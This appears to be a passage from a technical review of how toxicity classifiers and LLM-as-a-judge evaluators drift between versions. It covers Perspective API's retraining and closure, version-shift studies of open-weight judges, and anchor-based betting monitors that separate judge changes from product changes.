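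Pozzobon and colleagues found a published case with this structure. UDDIA, a detoxification method that a leading conference had accepted a couple of months earlier, took its baseline scores from a 2021 paper. When the researchers rescored the output of UDDIA and the baselines with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The baselines' scores fell too, and relative to them UDDIA was more toxic than its paper had reported. We would expect this if the inherited scores had made UDDIA look better, although it's one method on one measure. A later baseline that moved the other way, or a stricter version of the classifier, could just as easily hide a real improvement.

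A single study can also mix versions. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many scored new continuations but kept the prompts' 2020 labels. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the current classifier scores as non-toxic, and such prompts tend to produce milder continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts. Mixing versions had made the models look safer than they would have if either version had been used throughout.

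They advise researchers to rescore all available text and to publish the text, the scores and the date of scoring. They also suggest that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, to detect any change in the classifier before anyone compares scores from before and after it.

### The case for retraining

Freezing Perspective in 2017 would have been wrong. Fortune (2017) reported that the phrase "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87%. Jigsaw later presented its own examples, including a plain announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival that scored 0.82. Frequently attacked groups appeared disproportionately in toxic comments in the training data, so the model had learned to associate their names with toxicity. Jigsaw added thousands of non-toxic examples from Wikipedia articles to correct the imbalance.

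Language also changes. People invent new slurs, and they adopt coded terms partly to get past filters. A frozen classifier would be stable, but it would gradually miss more of the abuse in new text, so toxicity would appear to fall when people had only changed their vocabulary.

A publisher moderating comments wants the newest model, while a researcher comparing 2021 with 2023 needs the same model for both years. Jigsaw could have served both by keeping old versions available, or at least by attaching a version number to every score, but it did neither. It had a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't announce every update, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain UDDIA's change. Because they couldn't call the old versions, they couldn't work out when the scores had shifted, or in how many steps. Controlled studies of version change use open-weight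 judges for this reason.

I think the lack of a version number did more damage than the retraining. With a version number, HELM's maintainers would have known that their scores were out of date.

### One tool as filter, teacher and examiner

Developers of language models have used Perspective both before and after training. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind reported scoring text with it and removing what it flagged. Researchers also used its scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, and in methods such as DExperts, which steer a model away from text that resembles toxic examples. They then graded the results with Perspective or a benchmark built with it.

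An invented example shows why developers can't detect the classifier's mistakes from the final score. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 30% of a corpus's harmless sentences in African-American English, but only 5% of those in standard English. Filtering removes these sentences, and a model trained on the rest writes less of the dialect. The same classifier then gives that model a low toxicity score, and a developer would conclude that the filter had worked. The developer would need human readers, or a classifier with different biases, to discover the loss of dialect.

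Errors in the other direction also go undetected. If the classifier misses politely worded hatred, the filter leaves it in the corpus, the model can learn to produce it, and the final check passes it. Both failures violate the independence condition.

The checks on Perspective itself had a similar weakness, because many of the benchmarks used labels derived from the same rating scheme as its training data. High agreement with those labels showed that the model had learned the scheme, but it couldn't show that the scheme measured toxicity.

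Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circle amplifies errors. The mechanism is plausible, but they acknowledge that they haven't measured the amplification. They rely on earlier findings of bias and on the 241 papers, which show that filtering and grading with Perspective were both common, but not how many models went through both or how much worse those models became.

They qualify their criticism by noting that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw gave outsiders so much to work with. It published training data, model descriptions and studies of its model's biases, and ran a public competition to reduce those biases. Closed competitors have no comparable record, so a shorter list of known faults doesn't show that they are better. Perspective also detected hate speech better than academic models did in realistic conditions, although none of them did well.

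### Saving scores before the closure

After 31 December, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rescore texts with Perspective, so comparisons like the one by Pozzobon and colleagues will become impossible. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived scores for 77 public datasets. They submitted 6.16 million records between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and got scores for 5.9 million of them. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective doesn't support. Each record has an identifier, six attribute scores and the time of the query. The texts stay with their original publishers.

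Developers of a new toxicity classifier can run it on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective. With enough overlap, they could estimate how the new scores relate to the old ones and use that relation to continue a series of measurements. Estimating the relation is the first step of calibration, with the archive as the reference. The archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts, whose sentences now have a third set of scores, after those from 2020 and 2023.

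The archive of Perspective scores covers only the sentences already in it. A language model published in 2027 will have no Perspective scores for its output, only scores converted from another classifier. That conversion may not hold, because much of the archive consists of human comments, and two classifiers that agree on angry comments may disagree on a chatbot's smooth prose. Researchers also can't use the archive to test for bias in the usual way, by changing one word in a comment and seeing how the score changes.

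The archive's scores from 2026 can't reproduce the results of a 2021 paper, which used whatever model Jigsaw was running then. The archived scores might not even all come from one model, because Jigsaw could have updated it during the 14 weeks of scoring. Perspective gives no version number, so the time of each query is the best substitute. Some of the texts will also disappear, since several datasets depend on posts that platforms or users may delete.

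Teams with unpublished texts can still score them with Perspective before the end of the year, preferably using a pinned open-weight classifier as well so that they have both scores for the same items. Only existing users can do this, because Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February.

### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues draw up ten requirements, five technical and five about governance, each in response to something that went wrong with Perspective.

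| Requirement | What a successor should do | What went wrong with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a fixed version that users can cite | Results from different dates weren't comparable |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech and political incivility |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation so far | It flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech |
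| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree | Scores reflected the model's confidence on an artificial even split |
| Multilinguality | Report performance for every language | It scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages |
| Independence | Belong to no single company, and never both label training data and grade the result | One company controlled a tool that did both jobs |
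| Transparency | Publish the weights, training data and labelling rules | Outsiders could measure biases but not trace their causes |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and record disagreement | Averaged ratings hid systematic disagreement |
| Accountability | Let outsiders audit it continuously, and publish the fixes | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Spread funding over several institutions | One funder's exit ended the service |

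The independence requirement seems the hardest to enforce. Publishing a classifier's weights makes circular use easier, because its maintainers can't then stop developers from filtering their training data with it. The maintainers could partly remedy this by keeping a set of fresh human labels private and regularly checking the classifier on the output of new models. A tool that uses context, such as who is speaking and who is the target, also has to handle personal data about people who may already be victims of abuse.

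Hartmann and colleagues judge that no existing classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and its default model name points to the latest model. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take the definition of harmful content from a prompt, so users can specify what to measure. But the prompt is then part of the instrument, and researchers need to publish and pin it along with the weights.

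The proposal has no budget, and nobody has built or tested a system that meets all ten requirements. Part of it has a precedent, since Meta handed its benchmarking platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model for each language, along with the labelling guidelines. With the weights, researchers could keep scoring new text with a fixed version of Perspective, which they could never do while the service was running.

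## Replacing a judge with its next version: three open-weight transitions

Unlike with Perspective, anyone can download an old and a new version of an open-weight judge and give them the same items. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did this for three pairs of adjacent versions. They wanted to test whether newer judges are stricter, as people who plan automated review pipelines often assume.

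### The proposals and the judges

The items were 348 proposals for machine-learning research from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt research plans from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and left out the experimental results. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper's soundness, so each proposal has an approximate reference value. Zhang and Yang used 48 of the proposals as anchors, a fixed set for comparing old and new judges: 12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. Another 220 formed the main pool, and the last 80 were for experiments with extra information.

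The judges were Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, all with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The Qwen and Mistral updates kept the model's size, while Gemma 4 is a new generation and slightly larger. Each judge read one proposal at a time with a rubric, wrote a short justification and gave a score.

Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages. Before collecting any scores for a stage, they fixed its prompts, settings, analysis code and decision rules, and stored hashes of the files so that later edits would be detectable. They logged 17 amendments, most of which added tests. Some of the later analyses are exploratory.

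A newer model may score a proposal differently simply because it knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers sometimes gave both versions the same extra facts. In matched placebo trials, both versions received a packet in the same format with no useful information about the proposal.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a new version can change the scores. Suppose an old judge scores five proposals from 4 to 8, and three possible successors score them again:

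| Proposal | Old judge | Origin moves | Order changes | Resolution is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The mean is a poor guide here. It rises by one point when the origin moves, which is harmless, but also when the judge stops distinguishing between proposals. When the order changes, the mean stays at 6, but a funder who picks the best two would now fund C and E instead of D and E.

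A team with years of old scores might want a curve that converts each one into the score the new judge would have given. The curve should never convert a better old score into a worse new one. If only the origin has moved, "add 1" works for every proposal. If the order has changed, the curve would have to turn 4 into 5 and 5 into 4, which violates that requirement. If resolution is lost, a flat line at 7 reproduces the new scores perfectly, but those scores are useless for choosing between proposals.

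The general argument uses a simple model of a judge:

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the assessments of proposal $x$ on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w$ holds the weight of each criterion, $b$ is an offset, and $g$ is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. An origin change is a change in $b$, an order change is a change in the relative weights, and a loss of resolution means that $g$ has become nearly flat.

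Suppose one proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 4 and 8. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 6. If its successor puts three quarters of the weight on soundness, it gives them 7 and 5. A conversion curve converts an old score of 6 to a single new score, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Zhang and Yang prove that whenever the balance of the weights changes, a sufficiently varied pool will contain pairs whose order reverses. But the weights can't be observed, so the experiment can show what kind of change occurred but not which criterion gained weight.

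### Three upgrades, three different results

The table below gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores, with 95% intervals. Separation is the gap between clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1, as Spearman's correlation does. Turnover is the share of the top 30% that changes between two rounds of scoring.

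| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift, anchors | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) |
| Mean shift, pool | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) |
| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
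| τ, old against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover, old against new | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Turnover, same version twice (old; new) | 24%; 29% | 24%; 11% | 38%; 3% |

Qwen's newer version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point, so newer judges were not reliably stricter. The shift was similar on the anchors and in the pool, and Zhang and Yang classify it as mainly an origin change. But a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in the differences between old and new scores, so adjusting for the mean would still leave most individual proposals with the wrong score.

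Gemma's average shift was small because larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the best third. We would expect this pattern from a judge that had become better at telling good proposals from bad ones. Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. As with Perspective, a better version's scores may still not be comparable with the old ones.

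Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. The software was working, and the judge had written a justification specific to each proposal. In a separate test that asked only for a list of defects, it found slightly more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 on average compared with 8.0), while its predecessor had found fewer. Zhang and Yang conclude that the failure was in converting assessments to scores. However, in an exploratory check, they had another model compare the old and new justifications. Where Mistral's score had moved by at least a point, the two versions gave essentially the same assessment only 16% of the time. The new version therefore seems to have assessed many proposals differently as well, though no human checked the other model's comparisons.

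The collapse also depended on the prompt. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning cut the most common score's share of the anchors from 90% to 65%, though the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. Changing the sampling temperature made no difference. On 48 code-review items, the same model worked normally. It gave its most common score to 31% of them and separated correct from faulty code almost as well as its predecessor. Whether Mistral Small 3.2 is a usable judge therefore depends on the prompt and the kind of text.

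### How much of the turnover is noise

These judges sample their output at random, so the top 30% changes somewhat even when the same version scores everything twice. Zhang and Yang measured this change by scoring the pool a second time. For comparison, two random selections of 30% would have a turnover of 70%.

Upgrading Qwen changed 37% of the selection, not far above the 24% and 29% that changed when each version was run a second time. Gemma's 39% is well above its 24% and 11%. Mistral's 59% is the hardest to interpret. On a second pass, 38% of the old version's selection changed, compared with only 3% of the new version's. But the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so most of its top 30% was chosen by a tie-breaking rule that gives the same result each time.

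Zhang and Yang also report that the upgrade added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral over the average of the two same-version figures. These numbers imply total turnovers of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but only Qwen's total matches the main results. A different set of proposals or a different way of breaking ties might explain the discrepancy. The upgrade adds turnover in every version of the figures, but its exact share for Gemma and Mistral is uncertain.

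### Giving both versions the same facts

If the new version scored differently because it had more background knowledge, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. A model from a third family wrote roughly six neutral facts about each proposal, such as its method and datasets. Over 128 proposals scored by the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.16).

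The placebo packets contained general statements about the research area, and they narrowed the gap more than the real facts did. Qwen's gap went from 0.32 standard deviations without a packet to 0.24 with real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. Gemma's went from 0.26 to 0.23 with real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. The difference between facts and placebo could be chance, but there is no sign that the content of the facts helped. Without the placebo comparison, the researchers might have credited Qwen's small improvement to the facts.

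This doesn't rule out knowledge as an explanation. By a rough word-matching test, the packets covered only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, so both versions received background rather than the information needed to judge whether a proposal is sound. A second kind of packet listed the proposal's defects and covered 29% of the weaknesses. It seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. The repeat used only 33 proposals, and its interval (−0.49 to 0.33) is wide enough to include the earlier result.

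Memory might also contribute to the shift, because some of the papers were public when the newer models were trained. Qwen 3.6 could name 29% of the papers behind the proposals, and Qwen 3.5 could name 12%. The shift was larger for proposals Qwen 3.6 recognised, but these were also older and better rated, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory. Qwen became more lenient on proposals from every year, including 2026, so memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

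### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new version scores anything important. It has three steps, taken in order:

| Problem | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores are identical, or the separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge |
| Order | τ between the versions is below the τ of each version with itself | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
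| Origin | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Calibrate on the anchors |

The first step needs both of its tests. Mistral's separation of 0.24 is so close to the threshold that the separation test raised the alarm in only 51% of random resamples of the anchors, but the second test clearly detects the problem because 93% of scores fall on one value. For healthy judges, about 24 anchors were enough if the set deliberately included both clean and flawed items.

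The researchers then tried the thresholds on two commercial pairs, scoring the 48 anchors three times with each version. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. Its separation stayed high (3.11, down from 3.52), but 12.5% of decisions at a cut-off score of 6 changed, so the audit recommended calibration. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash. Its separation was better, but 16.7% of decisions changed, so the audit again recommended calibration.

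Both models in the GPT pair also scored the main pool. The shift there was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of decisions changed. The anchors probably understated the disagreement because half of them are clear cases, which rarely fall near the cut-off. A conversion curve fitted on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. It didn't change which proposals made the top 30%, since a rising curve preserves the ranking.

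These tests seem to have skipped the second step. On the anchors, the two GPT versions agreed with each other at a τ of 0.85, while their agreement with themselves was 0.92 and 0.89. In the pool, agreement between versions was 0.66, compared with 0.82 for GPT-5.5 with itself. Under the published rule, this is an order change and calls for rescoring. The same is true of Qwen, where the τ between versions was 0.61 and the versions' agreement with themselves was 0.70 and 0.68. The rule doesn't allow for chance or trivial differences, so almost every upgrade may require rescoring. It would need a margin before a team could rely on it.

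Calibration may not help much even where the audit recommends it. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted on 40 anchors reduced the average error in predicting the new score from 0.83 to 0.81 points, but for Gemma it increased the error from 1.01 to 1.20.

Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing data from the three open-weight pairs, so success on those pairs is weak evidence. Both commercial pairs were healthy, so nobody has yet tested the audit on an unfamiliar judge that had collapsed. Five upgrades are too few to show how often each problem occurs, and nearly all the evidence concerns research proposals. On the code-review items, Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared and Mistral's grew to 0.79 standard deviations, so a team would have to repeat the audit for each kind of text. The audit is a single check at the time of replacement, while *Who Drifted* (Li,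 2026) covers continuous monitoring.

### Accuracy can stay level while verdicts change

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured judges' accuracy against fixed labels. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one on three sets of paired answers, for a total of 18 comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, only two showed a clear improvement, both from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion Qwen3 model. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points.

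A new judge can match the old one's accuracy and still disagree with it on many items, so the two aren't necessarily interchangeable. Yang and colleagues' test takes the items that exactly one of the two judges gets right and checks whether one judge is right on more of them. If a new judge corrects 50 old errors and makes 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same and the test finds no difference, although 100 verdicts have changed. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many verdicts changed, so their results are compatible with large turnover.

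Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, did count the grades that went from right to wrong when the model changed and the prompts stayed the same. Their judges graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. With the simpler of two prompts, only 2.3% of grades did so between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades, but the share of correct grades fell by more than 20 points, which is only possible if the 28.0% refers to all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

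The same upgrade improved accuracy on both test sets with the other prompt, which has the judge answer a list of questions about each passage. A team that had validated only one prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Some of the losses with this prompt resemble Mistral's collapse. Among Gemini Flash versions, 18% of the newly wrong grades contradicted sound reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash made this classification, and the researchers spot-checked 50 cases.

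### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

A team could avoid all of this by never upgrading its judge, but the systems being scored would keep improving. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in models trained specifically to judge.

Three open-weight models were trained as judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better model. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly in both orderings of the pair, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

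Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and by 3.6 on average. The same three models without any judge training also did worse on the newer answers, by 3.5 points on average. The drop is therefore probably due to a strong model's wrong answers being harder to spot, rather than to the judges ageing.

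Retraining gives better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on the newer models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 points (from 53.3% to 60.9% for an 8-billion-parameter judge). The retrained judges also stayed usable on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those older answers. Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers takes less compute than full retraining. Singh and colleagues report that this nearly closed the gap for two of the three judges, but by their raw accuracies it recovered between none and about half of the gain from full retraining.

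Changing the questions lowered accuracy more than changing the systems did. The largest judge, trained with one common method on newer answers, was right 79% of the time on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but only 70% of the time on new questions. A team that keeps a pinned judge therefore needs new human labels when it rewrites its test, even if it still scores the same systems.

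## Telling a changed judge from a changed system: frozen anchor items

Suppose a company has a judge score its chatbot's answers between 0 and 1, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in a week. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. If the company rolls back a chatbot that hasn't got worse, it wastes work. If it blames the judge when the chatbot has got worse, users keep getting bad answers.

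Judges change often. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counts five versions of Anthropic's Opus released between February and September 2026. Zhang and Yang's proposed 200-call audit helps a team that knows a new version is coming, while Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* describes a monitor for unannounced changes.

### The argument from frozen items

Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside some answers as anchors, has people score them, and never changes the answers or the human scores. The current judge then rescores anchors at regular intervals among the new answers. If the chatbot gets worse, only the scores on new answers fall, because the anchors are fixed. A stricter judge gives lower scores to both the new answers and the anchors. So if the dashboard falls while the judge's average on the anchors holds at 0.70, the chatbot is the likelier cause. A fall in the anchor average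 from 0.70 to 0.62 means the judge has changed.

Li tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each anchor. Any fixed numbers could replace the human scores and the alarm would still be valid, because they cancel out when the monitor compares the judge's average gap now with its average gap at the start. Good human scores make the alarm faster, because the gap varies less from anchor to anchor than the raw score does if the judge roughly follows people. The team also needs the human scores after an alarm, to see whether the judge has moved towards people or away from them and to measure its error rates again.

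### A running bet that the judge has changed

For one rubric, such as helpfulness, let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human score. Li rescales the gap between them to run from 0 to 1:

$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means they agree. The baseline $q_0$ is the average of $g$ over all anchors when the original judge scores them. If $q_0$ is 0.55, the judge started out 0.10 more generous than people.

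The monitor then plays an imaginary betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each rescored anchor, multiplies its wealth by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

This is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and a second game with the sign reversed is a bet that it has become more lenient. The stake $\lambda$ may depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap on it keeps the wealth from going below zero.

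If the judge hasn't changed, $q_0 - g$ averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, and the monitor's expected wealth stays the same. If the judge's scores drop by 0.10, $g$ averages 0.50, and a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.05 on average.

Ville's inequality limits how often the monitor's wealth can grow large by chance. In a fair game that starts with 1, the probability of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. If it were higher, a player who stopped on reaching 200 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit holds however long the game runs, so a team can check the wealth after every anchor.

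With $R$ rubrics and two directions, the monitor runs $2R$ games at once, and each can raise a false alarm. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below an error budget $\alpha$, Li sets the threshold at $2R/\alpha$. With five rubrics and a budget of 5%, the threshold is 10/0.05, or 200. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) draws the same distinction for particle physics, where these methods need a correction for looking in several places but not for looking repeatedly.

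Wealth that grows by 5% at every anchor passes 200 after 109 anchors. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five new answers, the company will have served 545 answers by then. Real gaps vary around their average, which slows the growth. For example, multipliers of 1.25 and 0.85 average 1.05, but multiplying them together gives 1.06, while two multipliers of 1.05 give 1.10.

### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

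An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if someone runs it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. A dashboard reruns the test whenever data arrive, and every rerun is another chance for a false alarm. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), testing a growing sample five times raised the false-alarm rate to 16.5%. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), testing 100 times raised it to 37.6%. Betting methods kept the rate at about 3% and 2%, respectively, in the same simulations.

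Forbidding people to look at the data early doesn't work well. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook on the betting approach, points out that the wish to look is natural and that nobody can enforce a ban. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) mentions a study whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion, partly because her team had peeked at the data.

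Li compared the betting monitor with a rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry's default. The z-test checks the recent average gap against the baseline after each new anchor. Li used two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers scored on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts scored on four. On streams where nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, while the betting monitor did so 3% of the time on both.

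On HelpSteer2 streams where the judge changed, the z-test's reported rates imply an alarm in all 60 runs, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. Because the test also raises an alarm on three quarters of unchanged streams, an alarm increases the odds of a real change by only a third.

Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, gave fewer false alarms after Li tuned it on 60 unchanged streams, but it then missed most small changes. On HelpSteer2, it detected a change to a slightly more lenient judge in 8% of runs, the same as its false-alarm rate.

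### Two alarms and a guard window

The anchors can show that the judge has changed, but detecting changes in the product requires a second monitor. In Li's design, this main monitor uses a cheap judge to score every new answer and a strong judge to score a sample of them, then combines the scores with a form of prediction-powered inference. It runs a separate betting test for each combination of rubric and topic, and raises an alarm when quality seems to have fallen in any of them.

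The main monitor also relies on the strong judge, so if that judge becomes stricter, scores fall and the monitor may sound an alarm although the product is fine. Li therefore has the team wait after a main alarm for a set number of further answers, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the verdict is "judge"; otherwise it is "system". In one HelpSteer2 run, the judge changed at answer 300, the anchor alarm sounded at 735 and the main alarm at 1,098, so the verdict was "judge".

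The anchor alarm has to sound before the main monitor's alarm, or at most one guard window after it. Li tested this with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50 answers. With 200 anchors and a rescoring every 5 answers, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in none of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 answers, it did so in 48 of the 60. The anchor alarm still sounded in most cases, but its median delay had grown from 120 answers to 420, too late to prevent the wrong attribution.

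Making the main monitor more sensitive therefore makes this mistake more common, unless the team also rescores anchors more often or widens the window. In one series of HelpSteer2 tests, sampling more new answers with the strong judge raised the share of misattributed changes from 3% to 33%. The only drawback of a wider window is that the team learns later that its product is at fault. A wider window can't push false "judge" verdicts over the error budget, because Ville's inequality holds over any period.

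### A more lenient model and a stricter prompt

Li also tested two changes to a real judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first, which Li calls a silent version bump, replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model rather than simply the next version. Average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.03 to 0.07 on all four TL;DR rubrics. The second kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, which reserved the top mark for flawless work and told the judge to choose the lower score when torn. Average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four HelpSteer2 rubrics and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

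Each stream had 1,200 answers, any change came at answer 300, and each monitor had an error budget of 10%. The table gives results with 200 anchors and a rescoring every 5 answers. In 60 of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product got worse at the same time.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient model, verdict "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Lenient model, median delay | 498 answers | 555 answers |
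| Strict prompt, verdict "system", window of 50 | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Strict prompt, verdict "system", window of 150 | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Strict prompt, verdict "system", window of 300 | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Strict prompt, median delay | 370 answers | 205 answers |
| Worse product only, verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change, verdict "judge" | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

Detecting small changes takes many anchors. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 answers, the monitor detected the lenient model in only 7% of runs on either dataset. The 60 out of 60 figure is also slightly too high. Li's comparison of detectors gives the same monitor 97%, or 58 runs. The two missing runs match the two false alarms on unchanged streams, so those alarms probably sounded before the judge had changed.

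The lenient model's effect was never attributed to the product, but this is weak evidence that the anchors work, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them, as Li acknowledges. The stricter prompt is a better test. Of its 10 wrong attributions with the widest window, 3 came from runs where only the judge had changed. The other 7 came from runs where the product had also got worse, so the verdict was half right. The remaining 53 runs with both changes got the verdict "judge", which Li counts as correct, although the team would not learn about the fault in its product until someone had recalibrated the judge.

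Li's conclusion describes a guarantee that a changed judge will be mistaken for a changed system no more often than the error budget allows. The proofs cover only the opposite mistake, blaming the judge when it has not changed. On HelpSteer2, with a window of 50, the rate of the first mistake was 24%, over the 10% budget.

The streams replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge usually samples its output at random. If a team scores each anchor only once to set the baseline, the baseline will be slightly off, and a monitor that runs long enough will flag that error as a change in the judge. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would reduce the error.

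### What the monitor costs

Li reports costs as a percentage of the cost of having the strong judge score every new answer. The cheap judge adds 12.5%, the 30% sample 30%, and the anchors 20%. The total is about 64% in practice and up to 73% with the widest window. At Li's prices, monitoring 1,000 answers costs about $1.00 instead of $1.56. A cheaper setup costs 21% but misses most faults in the product.

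These figures leave out the human labels. Labelling 200 anchors at 50 cents each would cost $100, as much as using the judge to monitor 100,000 answers. Labelling is therefore the main expense for a small product.

### Choosing anchors

If an answer already has full marks, its score can't rise when a judge becomes more lenient. The lowest mark hides increased strictness in the same way. Scores for clear cases also rarely cross a pass mark, as in Zhang and Yang's GPT comparison.

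Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found a similar effect for another kind of anchor. Some benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed model instead of comparing all pairs. The researchers tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0 and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, gave a Kendall's τ of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking. Using o3, the strongest model, gave the lowest τ, 0.818. On about 500 of the prompts o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons couldn't show which of the other models was better.

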